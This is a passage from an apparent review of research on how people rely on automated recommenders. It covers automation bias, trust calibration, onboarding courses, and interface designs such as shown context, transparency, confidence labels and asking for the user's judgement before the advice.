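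The one exception was in testing the most complex diagnoses, which also required students to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repairs often skipped this step. They had got out of the habit of operating the controls themselves, and this seems to have affected their checking too.

Of the 18 students misled by the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to spot the error. Students who spotted it spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

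A first wrong diagnosis misled 43% of the aided students in this experiment and 20% of comparable students in the one with 88 people. The second group had an extra practice session, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the practice may not explain the lower rate.

### False alarms and misses

Two recommenders can be equally reliable overall and still call for different behaviour from their users. Suppose two versions of a collision warning system for drones each deal with 100 situations, 20 of them dangerous, and each is right 92% of the time. The first misses 8 of the dangers but never gives a false alarm, while the second catches all 20 but gives 8 false alarms.

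| System | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 8 dangers | 12 of 12 | 80 of 88 |
| Gives 8 false alarms | 20 of 28 | 72 of 72 |

A user should always act on an alarm from the system that misses dangers, but be wary when it is silent. With the system that gives false alarms, the user has reason to check each alarm but can rely on silence.

People seem to learn which kind of error an aid tends to make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

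Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. In ordinary use, a false alarm interrupts the user, while a miss may go unseen. In their experiment, both kinds lowered trust by similar amounts but had opposite effects on behaviour, so a trust rating alone would not have shown whether someone was ignoring alarms or watching more closely when there was no alarm.

The same reasoning applies to a recommender that always proposes something, if some of its proposals are more dependable than others. In the baggage screening study, the aid never missed a weapon but sometimes raised a false alarm. It was right 75% of the time overall, but a screener who kept separate counts for alarms and passed bags would have learned that the passed bags were always safe and only the alarms needed checking.

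With experience, users get better at deciding when to rely on a recommender and when to check it, but only if they know which kind of mistake they have seen. Someone who is unsure what an alarm means may mistake a correct warning for a false one and then learn to ignore the warnings they need.

### When reliability rises or falls

People should rely on a recommender more as it improves and less as it gets worse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether they do with 80 people recruited online. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, all without feedback.

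The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half, in steps of ten percentage points over six blocks of 50 images. The researchers measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own.

Switching rose by roughly 10 percentage points in the group whose aid improved and fell by roughly 15 in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Both changes were modest compared with those of a perfectly informed user, who would have gone from ignoring the aid to always following it as it improved, and the reverse as it got worse.

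It is unclear how participants could have learned anything without feedback. They may have judged the aid against their own answers. They were right more often than not, so a more reliable aid would have agreed with them more often.

Participants' trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Holland and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and others, which also gave no feedback, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

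Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then ran a similar experiment with another 80 people, who learned the right answer after every image. People whose aid started at 100% reliability trusted it more throughout than those whose aid started at 50%. Neither group's trust changed significantly as the aid's reliability changed, although the researchers had expected feedback to make trust follow reliability.

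This suggests that first impressions can last for 300 trials, even when people see every mistake. The evidence is less certain than it looks because the published test seems to treat each person's repeated ratings as coming from different people.

It is unclear whether feedback stabilised trust, as Holland and Neyedli suggest. Trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment without feedback, and neither experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Other differences between the experiments could matter, such as whether people committed to an answer before seeing the aid's.

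Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, particularly when the aid was getting worse. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people relied on the aid throughout and were perhaps complacent. The pattern does not show that they adjusted their reliance.

People's accuracy can rise with an aid's reliability even if they have learned nothing about how reliable it is. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time alone and accepts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however good the aid is. If the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, their accuracy will be 57.5% when the aid is right half the time and 82.5% when it is always right.

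These flat trust ratings are hard to reconcile with the results from Berlin, where a single failure lowered trust sharply, or with Hutchinson and colleagues' finding that people's estimates followed changes in reliability. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the chance that the next answer would be right, which people would judge from the aid's record. Holland and Neyedli asked whether people agreed that they could trust the system, which people could answer from a more general impression. The Berlin students also met only a handful of faults, and each took some work to deal with, so a wrong diagnosis probably stood out more than a wrong answer about coloured squares.

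### Whether familiarity corrects a new user's errors

Experience seems able to either correct a new user's errors or replace them with complacency, depending largely on what the user gets to see. Together, the rule for when checking is worthwhile and the Beta calculation show how the same habits can lead to either result.

As in the earlier example, suppose that a check corrects four in five errors, an uncaught error loses 10 points and a check loses 1. Checking is worthwhile if the recommender is right less than 87.5% of the time. A newcomer with a Beta(1,1) prior estimates its accuracy at 50%, so they should check at first. If the first seven recommendations are all right, their estimate rises to 8/9, or about 89%, and they should stop checking.

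A newcomer who stops checking after seven correct recommendations has made a good decision if the recommender is right 95% of the time. But about 13% of newcomers would also see seven correct recommendations at the start from a recommender that is right only 75% of the time, and they would stop checking when it was still worthwhile. They would soon discover their mistake if they received feedback. Otherwise, they would have no reason to start checking again, because they would no longer see the recommender's errors.

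People can become complacent in this way without being lazy or having blind faith in machines. This helps explain why the students in Berlin did not become steadily more complacent. They had instructions to check every diagnosis, and the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Manzey and colleagues note that their experiments covered in a few hours what normally develops over months or years, so they can't rule out a slower decline in checking.

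Disuse can also persist with experience. *Leaving money on the table* describes an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People using the aid always did worse than they could have with the best possible strategy, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their use of the aid enough when it was more reliable or when they needed it more. The experiment compared people with different aids, not new and experienced users, but it shows that making an aid more reliable does not by itself eliminate disuse.

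None of these experiments measured whether users' doubt about whether they are using the recommender correctly fades with experience. It probably does, since people tend to worry less about a routine they have repeated many times without trouble. But users could lose this doubt without learning to use the recommender correctly. Suppose a participant in the vehicle task reads the Recommender's bars backwards but accepts Plan A anyway. Three times out of four, the feedback will show that they chose the right vehicle. They may reasonably conclude that they understand the display, and keep reading it backwards until they need it to catch a mistake.

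## Training and onboarding before first use

Someone who reads the Recommender's bars backwards may work for weeks without noticing. A trainer could catch the mistake in a minute by asking them which of two bars shows the better score.

Training before first use can teach people how to operate a recommender and interpret its output, how often and where it fails, and how to check its proposals. Teaching people to operate it is the most direct way to resolve their doubts about whether they are using it correctly, and it also helps those who don't realise they are using it wrongly. Knowing how often and where it fails helps users decide how far to trust it and which cases to be suspicious of. Learning to check proposals lets them test an individual one even if they know nothing about the recommender's record. Practising the task unaided also shows them how good their own judgement is.

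Training for automated systems often covers the controls and displays but not how best to use the automation. Under the earlier rules for following and checking advice, this can backfire. One user thought there was a 60% chance they were using a recommender correctly, which put its effective accuracy at 74% and made checking worthwhile. If instruction raises that estimate to 95%, the effective accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. If an uncaught error still loses 10 points and a check still catches 80% of errors, the user expects a check to save 0.12 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.96 points. A check loses 1 point, so they stop checking.

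Skipping the check is the right decision if the recommender is as good as the user thinks. If it is right only 75% of the time, each check would have saved 2 points on average, and the training has removed the doubt that kept the user careful.

Operating instructions may be enough when users quickly see the results of their choices. In experiments reported in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 people drilled for imaginary oil by clicking on a map, some with an AI that suggested where to click. A short tutorial explained only how to play, but every click immediately showed how much oil it had found. People followed the AI's suggestions more closely when it was more accurate, although its accuracy had less effect on their opinions of it in a survey afterwards.

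Solans and colleagues cite earlier evidence that telling people an AI is accurate affects their reliance less than letting them see it make correct recommendations. Many real users can't learn this way on the job. A parole board may wait years to find out whether a prisoner it released has committed another crime, so its members would have to learn about a recommender's mistakes from old cases.

### Training with an aid that fails

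A trainer can let people experience a recommender's failures before they depend on it. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper tried this in 2006 with the simulated spacecraft life-support system used in the other Berlin experiments. Some trainees received false diagnoses from the aid during training, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system's readings any more often while the aid reported no fault.

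The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so the Berlin researchers tested the reverse case in another experiment. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained people with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm.

In one experiment, researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students practised finding and repairing faults by hand in a four-hour session, and learned to use the aid on a different day. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. Training with the aid lasted an hour and included ten faults. The aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten for half the students, while for the other half it gave no alarm for two and correctly diagnosed the other eight. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and an experimenter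 gave them feedback every 20 minutes.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the tenth fault in time | 80% | 18% |
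| Failed to notice the thirteenth fault in time | 22% | 18% |

The training made students watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, and most of them detected the first fault it missed. The students who had only received a warning caught up by the thirteenth fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the tenth during normal work.

These percentages come from very few students. The 80% fits 8 of 10 and the 22% fits 2 of 9, although the second group should have had 12 students, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The gap at the tenth fault is still hard to attribute to chance.

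The training made no difference to how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check the diagnoses, and 74% of all students accepted the aid's false diagnosis of the last fault. About a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong.

The students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. This suggests that teaching people to check would help, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check more, so the students who checked more may have differed in other ways, such as understanding the system better.

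### Why the lesson did not transfer

Bahner and colleagues attribute the result to the students' ability to trust one function of the aid more than another. The training had exposed a weakness in the aid's alarms, but its diagnoses had always been correct.

The Beta calculation shows how reasonable this was. A student who starts with no idea how reliably the aid detects or diagnoses faults, and then sees it detect 8 of 10 in training, should estimate that it detects 9/12, or 75%. The aid also diagnosed all 8 of those faults correctly, so the student should estimate that 9/10, or 90%, of its diagnoses are correct. By the last fault, the student has seen 11 more correct diagnoses, which raises that estimate to 95%.

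The students therefore had little reason to doubt the diagnoses. Their mistake was skipping a check they had been warned to make, and they had not learned to make it from the missed alarms.

Another possible explanation is that the students had practised a different skill. The experimenter gave them feedback on watching readings while the aid was silent, but not on testing a diagnosis after an alarm. The experiment can't separate what the students believed about the aid from what they were used to doing.

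A similar gap can remain after a week. In another simulated process-control task, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed a fault. The type of training had also affected how much people trusted the aid, but this effect disappeared during the test.

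Trainees therefore need to see every important way a recommender can go wrong, because seeing a single dramatic failure is unlikely to make them careful in general. Bahner and colleagues draw the same conclusion for each function of an automated aid.

### A ten-minute introduction

Most organisations would struggle to give every new user two days of practice. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, tested a much shorter form of onboarding with 480 people from five European countries. The whole online session averaged about ten minutes.

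Half the participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The others read profiles of prisoners and estimated how likely each was to be arrested for a new violent crime within two years. Participants didn't have to be experts. Everyone has experience of recognising faces, but predicting crimes was probably new to most of them.

During onboarding, participants judged ten pairs of photographs or five profiles on their own. They then saw a table with their answers beside the AI's, and half of them also saw the correct answers. Next, they judged 30 more pairs or 15 more profiles, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, depending on the group.

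The table shows how much the best and worst AIs changed people's accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for people without onboarding come from Estévez Almenzar's earlier experiments.

| Task | AI's accuracy | No onboarding | Saw the AI's answers | Also saw correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs | 95% | +7 | +7 | +14 |
| Hard photographs | 5% | −14 | −12 | −4 |
| Easy photographs | 95% | +10 | +4 | +4 |
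| Easy photographs | 5% | −3 | −13 | −2 |
| Hard profiles | 95% | +4 | +10 | +6 |
| Hard profiles | 5% | −15 | −13 | −8 |
| Easy profiles | 95% | +5 | +3 | −1 |
| Easy profiles | 5% | −13 | −11 | −11 |

Onboarding worked best for hard photographs when people saw the correct answers. These people gained twice as much from the good AI as people without onboarding did, and lost much less from the bad one.

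Onboarding that left out the correct answers could make a bad AI more harmful. On easy photographs, the bad AI lowered accuracy by 13 points among people whose onboarding had shown only the AI's answers, compared with 3 points among those with no onboarding. Estévez Almenzar warns that onboarding may make a poor aid seem more credible than it is. People could see where the AI disagreed with them but not who was right, and some may have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

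The results for prisoner profiles were weaker. Seeing the correct answers reduced the harm from the bad AI on hard profiles but made little difference on easy ones. On easy profiles, people who had been through onboarding were better at telling the good AI from the bad one in a later survey, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Each figure in the table is an average of only 20 people, and participants were not randomly assigned to receive onboarding. The difference in the AI's effect on accuracy between people with and without onboarding was small but statistically significant for photographs, and not significant for profiles (p = 0.189).

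An AI that is wrong 95% of the time is unusually easy to spot in ten cases. More realistically, users need to tell a recommender that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The weaker one has about a one in four chance of getting at least nine of ten cases right, so a new user could easily mistake it for the better one.

People who were new to predicting crimes also seemed to learn the task from the AI. Among those who judged hard profiles after seeing only the AI's answers, people with the good AI were right 72% of the time before seeing its suggestion on each case, compared with 39% for people with the bad AI. The groups did about equally well on the first five of the 15 profiles, and their accuracy diverged later.

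Forming your own opinion first may help less if you learned the task alongside a bad recommender. You may have learned its mistakes, and then take its agreement as confirmation. Practising with correct answers before seeing any recommendations should reduce this danger.

Estévez Almenzar varied what people saw of the AI's performance, but not whether they doubted that they were using it correctly. Participants did everything in one sitting, so the results cannot show whether the benefits last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes studying this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of practice, then testing them later on claims they have not seen before. It cautions that a test after one week does not establish effects over months. Repeated tests also cause a problem, because an earlier test can act as practice for a later one.

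### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This seems to conflict with the Berlin training results, but Manzey co-wrote the review and worked on the training experiments, so the conclusion probably does not mean that training can't help.

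Two of the 11 students who had trained with missed alarms still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, and most accepted the false diagnosis. The results agree with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate", but if the review means that training makes no difference, they contradict it, at least for the type of failure the students had practised with.

The evidence is less encouraging for warnings. All the Berlin students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it, but many still didn't check it properly. This shows that a warning is not enough on its own. The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped.

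In their trial *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT for diagnosis. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that 44 doctors first completed 20 hours of training in how such systems work, how to spot errors and how to keep their own judgement independent. They then diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult the AI. For half the doctors, the AI's suggestions contained deliberate errors on three of the cases.

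Doctors whose AI made errors in three cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI made none. AI-Rx reports a 14-point reduction, but the averages differ by 11.6 points, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 23 points.

AI-Rx argues from this result that the answer is better system design, not better education. The trial does not support that comparison, because all the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had been trained. The trial varied the AI's errors, not the doctors' training, so it can show that trained doctors are still vulnerable but not whether untrained doctors would also have lost 12 points or might have lost 30.

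*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, also recruited only trained participants, so it can't isolate the effect of training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then practise with a chatbot. To measure the effect of such a course, researchers would need to give the same wrong advice to students who took it and students who did not, then compare their responses.

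### An onboarding sequence for the vehicle task

The following short course for new users of the Recommender combines these findings. It is an illustration, and its order and length are guesses.

The course begins with the display alone. The trainee sees bars for two vehicles, says which has the better score and immediately learns whether that was right. The feedback has to be about the reading, not the mission, because a trainee who misreads the bars can still usually succeed by accepting Plan A. It should also confirm correct readings, since people can use a system correctly and still want reassurance. The trainee can move on after five correct readings in a row. Someone who is guessing has only about a 3% chance of getting any given five readings all right.

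The trainee then works through six missions where the Recommender is right, calculating both vehicles' totals and comparing them with the graph. One of these missions contains an error too small to change which vehicle is better. This teaches the trainee to check whether an error changes the answer before rejecting the plan.

Six failures follow, covering both of the Recommender's known faults. In the earlier example, the aerial vehicle scores 12 and the ground vehicle 10, and rain should add 5 to the ground vehicle's score. The Recommender might omit the rain and leave the score at 10, or include it but add only 1, making the score 11. Either way, it wrongly proposes the ground vehicle. A trainee who has practised only with missing conditions may see the rain on the graph, assume the plan is correct and accept it.

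By this point a trainee will have seen six right proposals and six wrong ones, and one who kept count might conclude that the Recommender is right only half the time. The trainer should explain that the course includes extra failures and that the Recommender's actual accuracy is 75%.

The course ends with 20 ordinary missions under the usual 25-second limit. The advice is right on 15 and wrong on 5, in random order, and nothing on the screen reminds the trainee to check. Trainees get feedback after each mission. A trainee who accepts every plan will score 75%, so the trainer should count misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice) separately. Asking what was wrong with each rejected plan also helps, because someone who rejects plans at random will still catch some bad ones.

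Five wrong proposals are too few to prove that someone can check reliably. A trainee who catches only half of the Recommender's errors has about a 19% chance of catching at least four of the five. More missions would give a better estimate, and a second test some weeks later would show whether the trainee still checks.

The trainer can use the results to decide what to teach next. Someone who finds the errors with unlimited time but misses them in 25 seconds already understands the display but needs a faster way to check it.

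## Interface designs that help an unsure user

Users are trained before they start the real work and forget some of what they learn, but they see the screen at every decision. Designers have therefore tried to put on the screen some of what a new user would otherwise have to remember or guess. The table lists six such designs and the question each could help an unsure user answer.

| Design | What the user sees | Question it addresses |
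|---|---|---|
| Context before the advice | The conditions that affect the decision | Do I understand the situation? |
| Transparency | How the recommender reached its proposal | What did it take into account? |
| Stated confidence | How likely the proposal is to be right | Can I trust it this time? |
| Support for earlier steps | Relevant facts, sorted or highlighted | Have I looked at what matters? |
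| Judgement before the advice | A request for the user's own answer | What would I do without it? |
| Feedback on operation | What the user entered and whether the case suits the aid | Am I using it correctly? |

Only feedback on operation directly addresses users' doubt about whether they are using the aid correctly, and it has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have mostly tested the other designs on people they had already trained, and rarely asked whether they felt unsure about using the aid.

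### Context before the advice

A recommender can show the user the situation first and its proposal afterwards. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this with people recruited online, who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land or abort. Six charts described the probe's planned flight path, including its speed and how hot it would get. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the answer from an AI called the Mission Computer, and then made a final decision with no time limit.

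Some participants saw only the charts. The others first saw three screens of context, which showed the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky and saw the AI's answer to the same question before moving on to the charts.

The experiment had two phases with 90 participants each. In one phase, the AI's advice on landing was always right. Before seeing the advice, participants without context about the situation chose the same answer as the AI about 60% to 85% of the time, and those with context did so about 80% to 95% of the time, so context helped people reach the right answer by themselves. After seeing the advice, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so following perfect advice made up for the lack of context.

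In the other phase, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. Participants with context accepted significantly less of the wrong advice (acceptance fell towards 40%) and tended to accept more of the right advice. Context therefore reduced misuse without obviously increasing disuse, though much misuse remained. Context also took more effort and mental work.

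This was a favourable test of showing context, because the AI failed in certain weather and only the participants with context saw the weather. A designer who doesn't know when a recommender fails could easily choose context that doesn't help users predict its mistakes.

Srivastava and colleagues describe their technique as a way of ordering information, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of order. The comparison group never saw the context, so the benefit may have come from having more information, regardless of when it appeared. A test of order would need another group that saw the same three screens after the recommendation.

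The technique's effect on trust is also less clear than the summaries suggest. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the study, reports that the technique calibrated people's trust in the AI. Participants did become more selective about the AI's advice, but their ratings of its capabilities did not differ significantly with the amount of context.

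*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) later compared context with explanations, using the AI that was right 60% of the time. The explanation was one sentence, shown with the AI's advice, that named two or three charts as the reason for it. When the advice was wrong, those charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so an attentive reader could catch the mistake.

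Participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time when they had neither context nor an explanation, and about 80% of the time when they had either or both. People who had only the explanation changed their answers to match the AI's slightly more often than people who had context. The statistical support for this difference is unclear, because the paper reports a p-value far below 0.0001, but the test statistic beside it would normally give about 0.02.

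The comparison covered 180 people, but Srivastava and Feigh reused results from the earlier experiments for the group that got context and the group that got no help. They therefore did not randomly assign people to get either context or an explanation, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

In both studies, some participants were also asked to mark each chart as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" before deciding. This step was the main reason some groups took longer. In the original study, it tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, without significantly improving decisions.

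Context will not help users who can't interpret it. Someone who misreads the map of dust storms misjudges the situation and may reject good advice more confidently. The Mars experiments provide little evidence about such people, because participants had to get at least five of six practice missions right before they could continue.

### Transparency about the calculation

A transparent display shows the user how a recommender reached its proposal. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the fuller display reduced disuse but not misuse. It also helped users make correct decisions faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust.

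*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, examined whether these effects depend on how reliable the aid is. In each mission, participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The Recommender was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others. A mission counted as unreliable if any of the information was wrong, even if the plan was right.

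Everyone saw a graph of each vehicle's final scores. The more transparent version also showed which conditions the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each.

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right plan and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
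| Ease of use, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

When the Recommender was less reliable, participants with the less transparent display did clearly worse on the measure in the first row. Its reliability made no significant difference to those with the more transparent display. People who could see the calculation could apparently recognise good advice even from an aid that often made mistakes. But this measure is stricter than disuse, because someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information also counts as having failed.

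Transparency did not reduce misuse of the more reliable Recommender. Participants accepted 35% of its wrong plans with the more transparent display and 33% with the less transparent one. With the more transparent display, they accepted only 24% of the less reliable Recommender's wrong plans. The researchers suspect that people looked less closely at the calculations of an aid that was usually right, as the rule for worthwhile checking also predicts, but the experiment did not track gaze.

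An explanation also has to make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the vehicle task, users can quickly spot a missing rain symbol. But if the Recommender includes the rain and adds 1 instead of 5, the user has to compare the graph with the map, which may take almost as long as solving the task.

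The more transparent display puts a green outline around the better bar for each score, which might help users read the graph if they can't remember whether short bars are good. The outline follows the Recommender's own calculation, even when that calculation is wrong, so it doesn't help users judge whether the graph is correct. The researchers did not test the outline separately.

### Stated confidence

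Some recommenders show how likely each proposal is to be right. This can help a user who knows the average error rate but not which cases to worry about.

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants were more likely to reject advice labelled "somewhat confident" than advice labelled "highly confident", whether the advice was right or wrong. They also took longer on the "somewhat confident" missions and found them more demanding. Overall, participants who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't, and the labels did not affect time, workload, trust or ease of use. Tatasciore and colleagues explain that the two labels appeared about equally often, so their effects roughly cancelled out.

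The labels also could not have raised accuracy much. Suppose a participant would be right 84% of the time alone, as the average participant without labels was in practice. By the simple decision rule, they should follow highly confident advice and otherwise use their own answer. They would then be right in about 87% of missions (90% in the half where they follow the advice and 84% in the other half). Participants with labels were actually right in about 85% of missions, and those without labels in about 84%.

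Labels are more useful when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. The aid's advice was right 89% of the time when it was given with high confidence and 25% of the time when given with low confidence. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability.

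Some of these pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice. This made sense with that aid, although it meant rejecting the quarter of such advice that was right. The same habit would have been a mistake in the vehicle task, because 60% of the "somewhat confident" proposals were right. A new user can't tell from the words "low confidence" whether always rejecting the advice makes sense.

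Labels may also matter more when people are busy. Graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a likely one, have improved performance in studies where participants also had another task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check may depend more on such cues, though their own participants had only the vehicle task.

A confidence label can introduce a new doubt. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's performance, but one participant said, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

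A confidence label may also reassure someone who has set up the problem incorrectly. If they enter the wrong search area, "highly confident" describes a plan for the wrong place, but it could still stop them from looking for their mistake. The researchers did not test this.

### Support for earlier steps

A recommender's proposal comes after someone has found and interpreted information. Software can help with these earlier steps and leave the conclusion to the user. This idea dates back to at least 1986. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work from that year on systems that recommend which source to consult next and when to stop searching.

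Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, compared smaller and larger amounts of help. Their 18 participants were recent medical graduates or students who had finished at least two years of medical school. They had to find the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to one of over 400,000 labels. This takes judgement because an abbreviation like "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or medical student.

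At first, the participants found the terms themselves. The software then suggested ten labels to some participants for each term they highlighted. These suggestions cut the typical time to choose a label from six seconds to three without reducing overall accuracy. When a term was hard and the right label was not among the ten, participants searched for a better one more than 80% of the time.

Participants who had learned where the software usually failed were less careful where they expected it to do well, which made them more likely to make mistakes when it failed there. The researchers removed the right label from some lists that would normally have included it. These participants searched further in 73% of these cases and got only 53% of the terms completely right, compared with 76% in the other groups.

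Most participants later received notes in which the software had already marked many terms and chosen their labels. They could accept, change or delete each suggestion. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions, but the typical participant also accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Ten people accepted the label "persistence", a term for mental perseverance, for a patient's persistent cough. Participants in a group that also saw wrongly marked passages kept a third of them.

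The completed suggestions also made people overlook what the software had left out. Participants who had the suggestions found 58% of the remaining terms, compared with 74% for those without them. The 74% figure comes from only three people, but participants with the suggestions also did worse than they had done earlier. None of them noticed this, and they all said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

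Participants with completed suggestions were about two seconds faster than the others when a suggestion was right and about five seconds slower when its label was wrong. Because 81% of the suggestions were right, participants saved an average of less than a second per suggestion.

One group also saw a flag showing whether the software had high or low confidence in each label. The flags were informative, since 90% of the high-confidence labels were right, compared with 70% of the low-confidence ones. But the flags made no noticeable difference to how many mistakes people corrected, and participants said they gave them little attention.

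Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested support for earlier steps with 32 professional airline pilots. The pilots sat at a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports, and had to choose where to land after something went wrong. There were four versions of the tablet's software, each used by eight pilots:

- The plain version showed a table of facts about each airport.
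- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and proposed up to three.
- The continuous version made no proposals, but highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, starting before the emergency.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed while the pilots were on their way there. The software favoured Hanover, which looked like a good choice, but it did not take into account that Hanover was filling up with other diverted aircraft.

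| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version led to significantly more of these mistakes than the plain table. The groups were too small to show that continuous support was safer than recommendations. Highlights can also push people towards a conclusion. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they considered the runways safe.

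The effect on decision time depended on the emergency. After an engine failure, pilots with the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, though the difference for recommendations alone was just short of statistical significance. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots with the combined version had already made a plan during normal flight and needed the recommendation only to confirm it. When Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry and took about equally long with each version.

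Nine pilots said that continuous support would also help them get to know the system and stay aware of their situation. An aid that appears only in emergencies is likely to remain unfamiliar, so the user has to work out what its colours mean during the emergency.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either an AI chat assistant that answered their questions or a dashboard of charts for three manufacturing tasks. The assistant reduced workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but these benefits shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither tool made decisions consistently more accurate. The researchers recommend combining the two so that users can ask a question and then inspect the evidence behind the answer. They measured how willing people were to rely on each tool in future, so their results do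 not show whether either one reduces misuse.

### A judgement before the advice

An interface can also discourage people from accepting advice too quickly by making them think first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting one. A recommender can hide its proposal until the user gives their own answer, impose a short wait, or prompt the user for reasons the proposal might be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests milder measures, such as an extra click before an important decision.

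If the vehicle task worked this way, participants would pick a vehicle before seeing Plan A. Those who always approve Plan A would then have to compare the vehicles at least once. The design would also leave a record of the original choice for participants who tend to give up a sound judgement when a machine disagrees.

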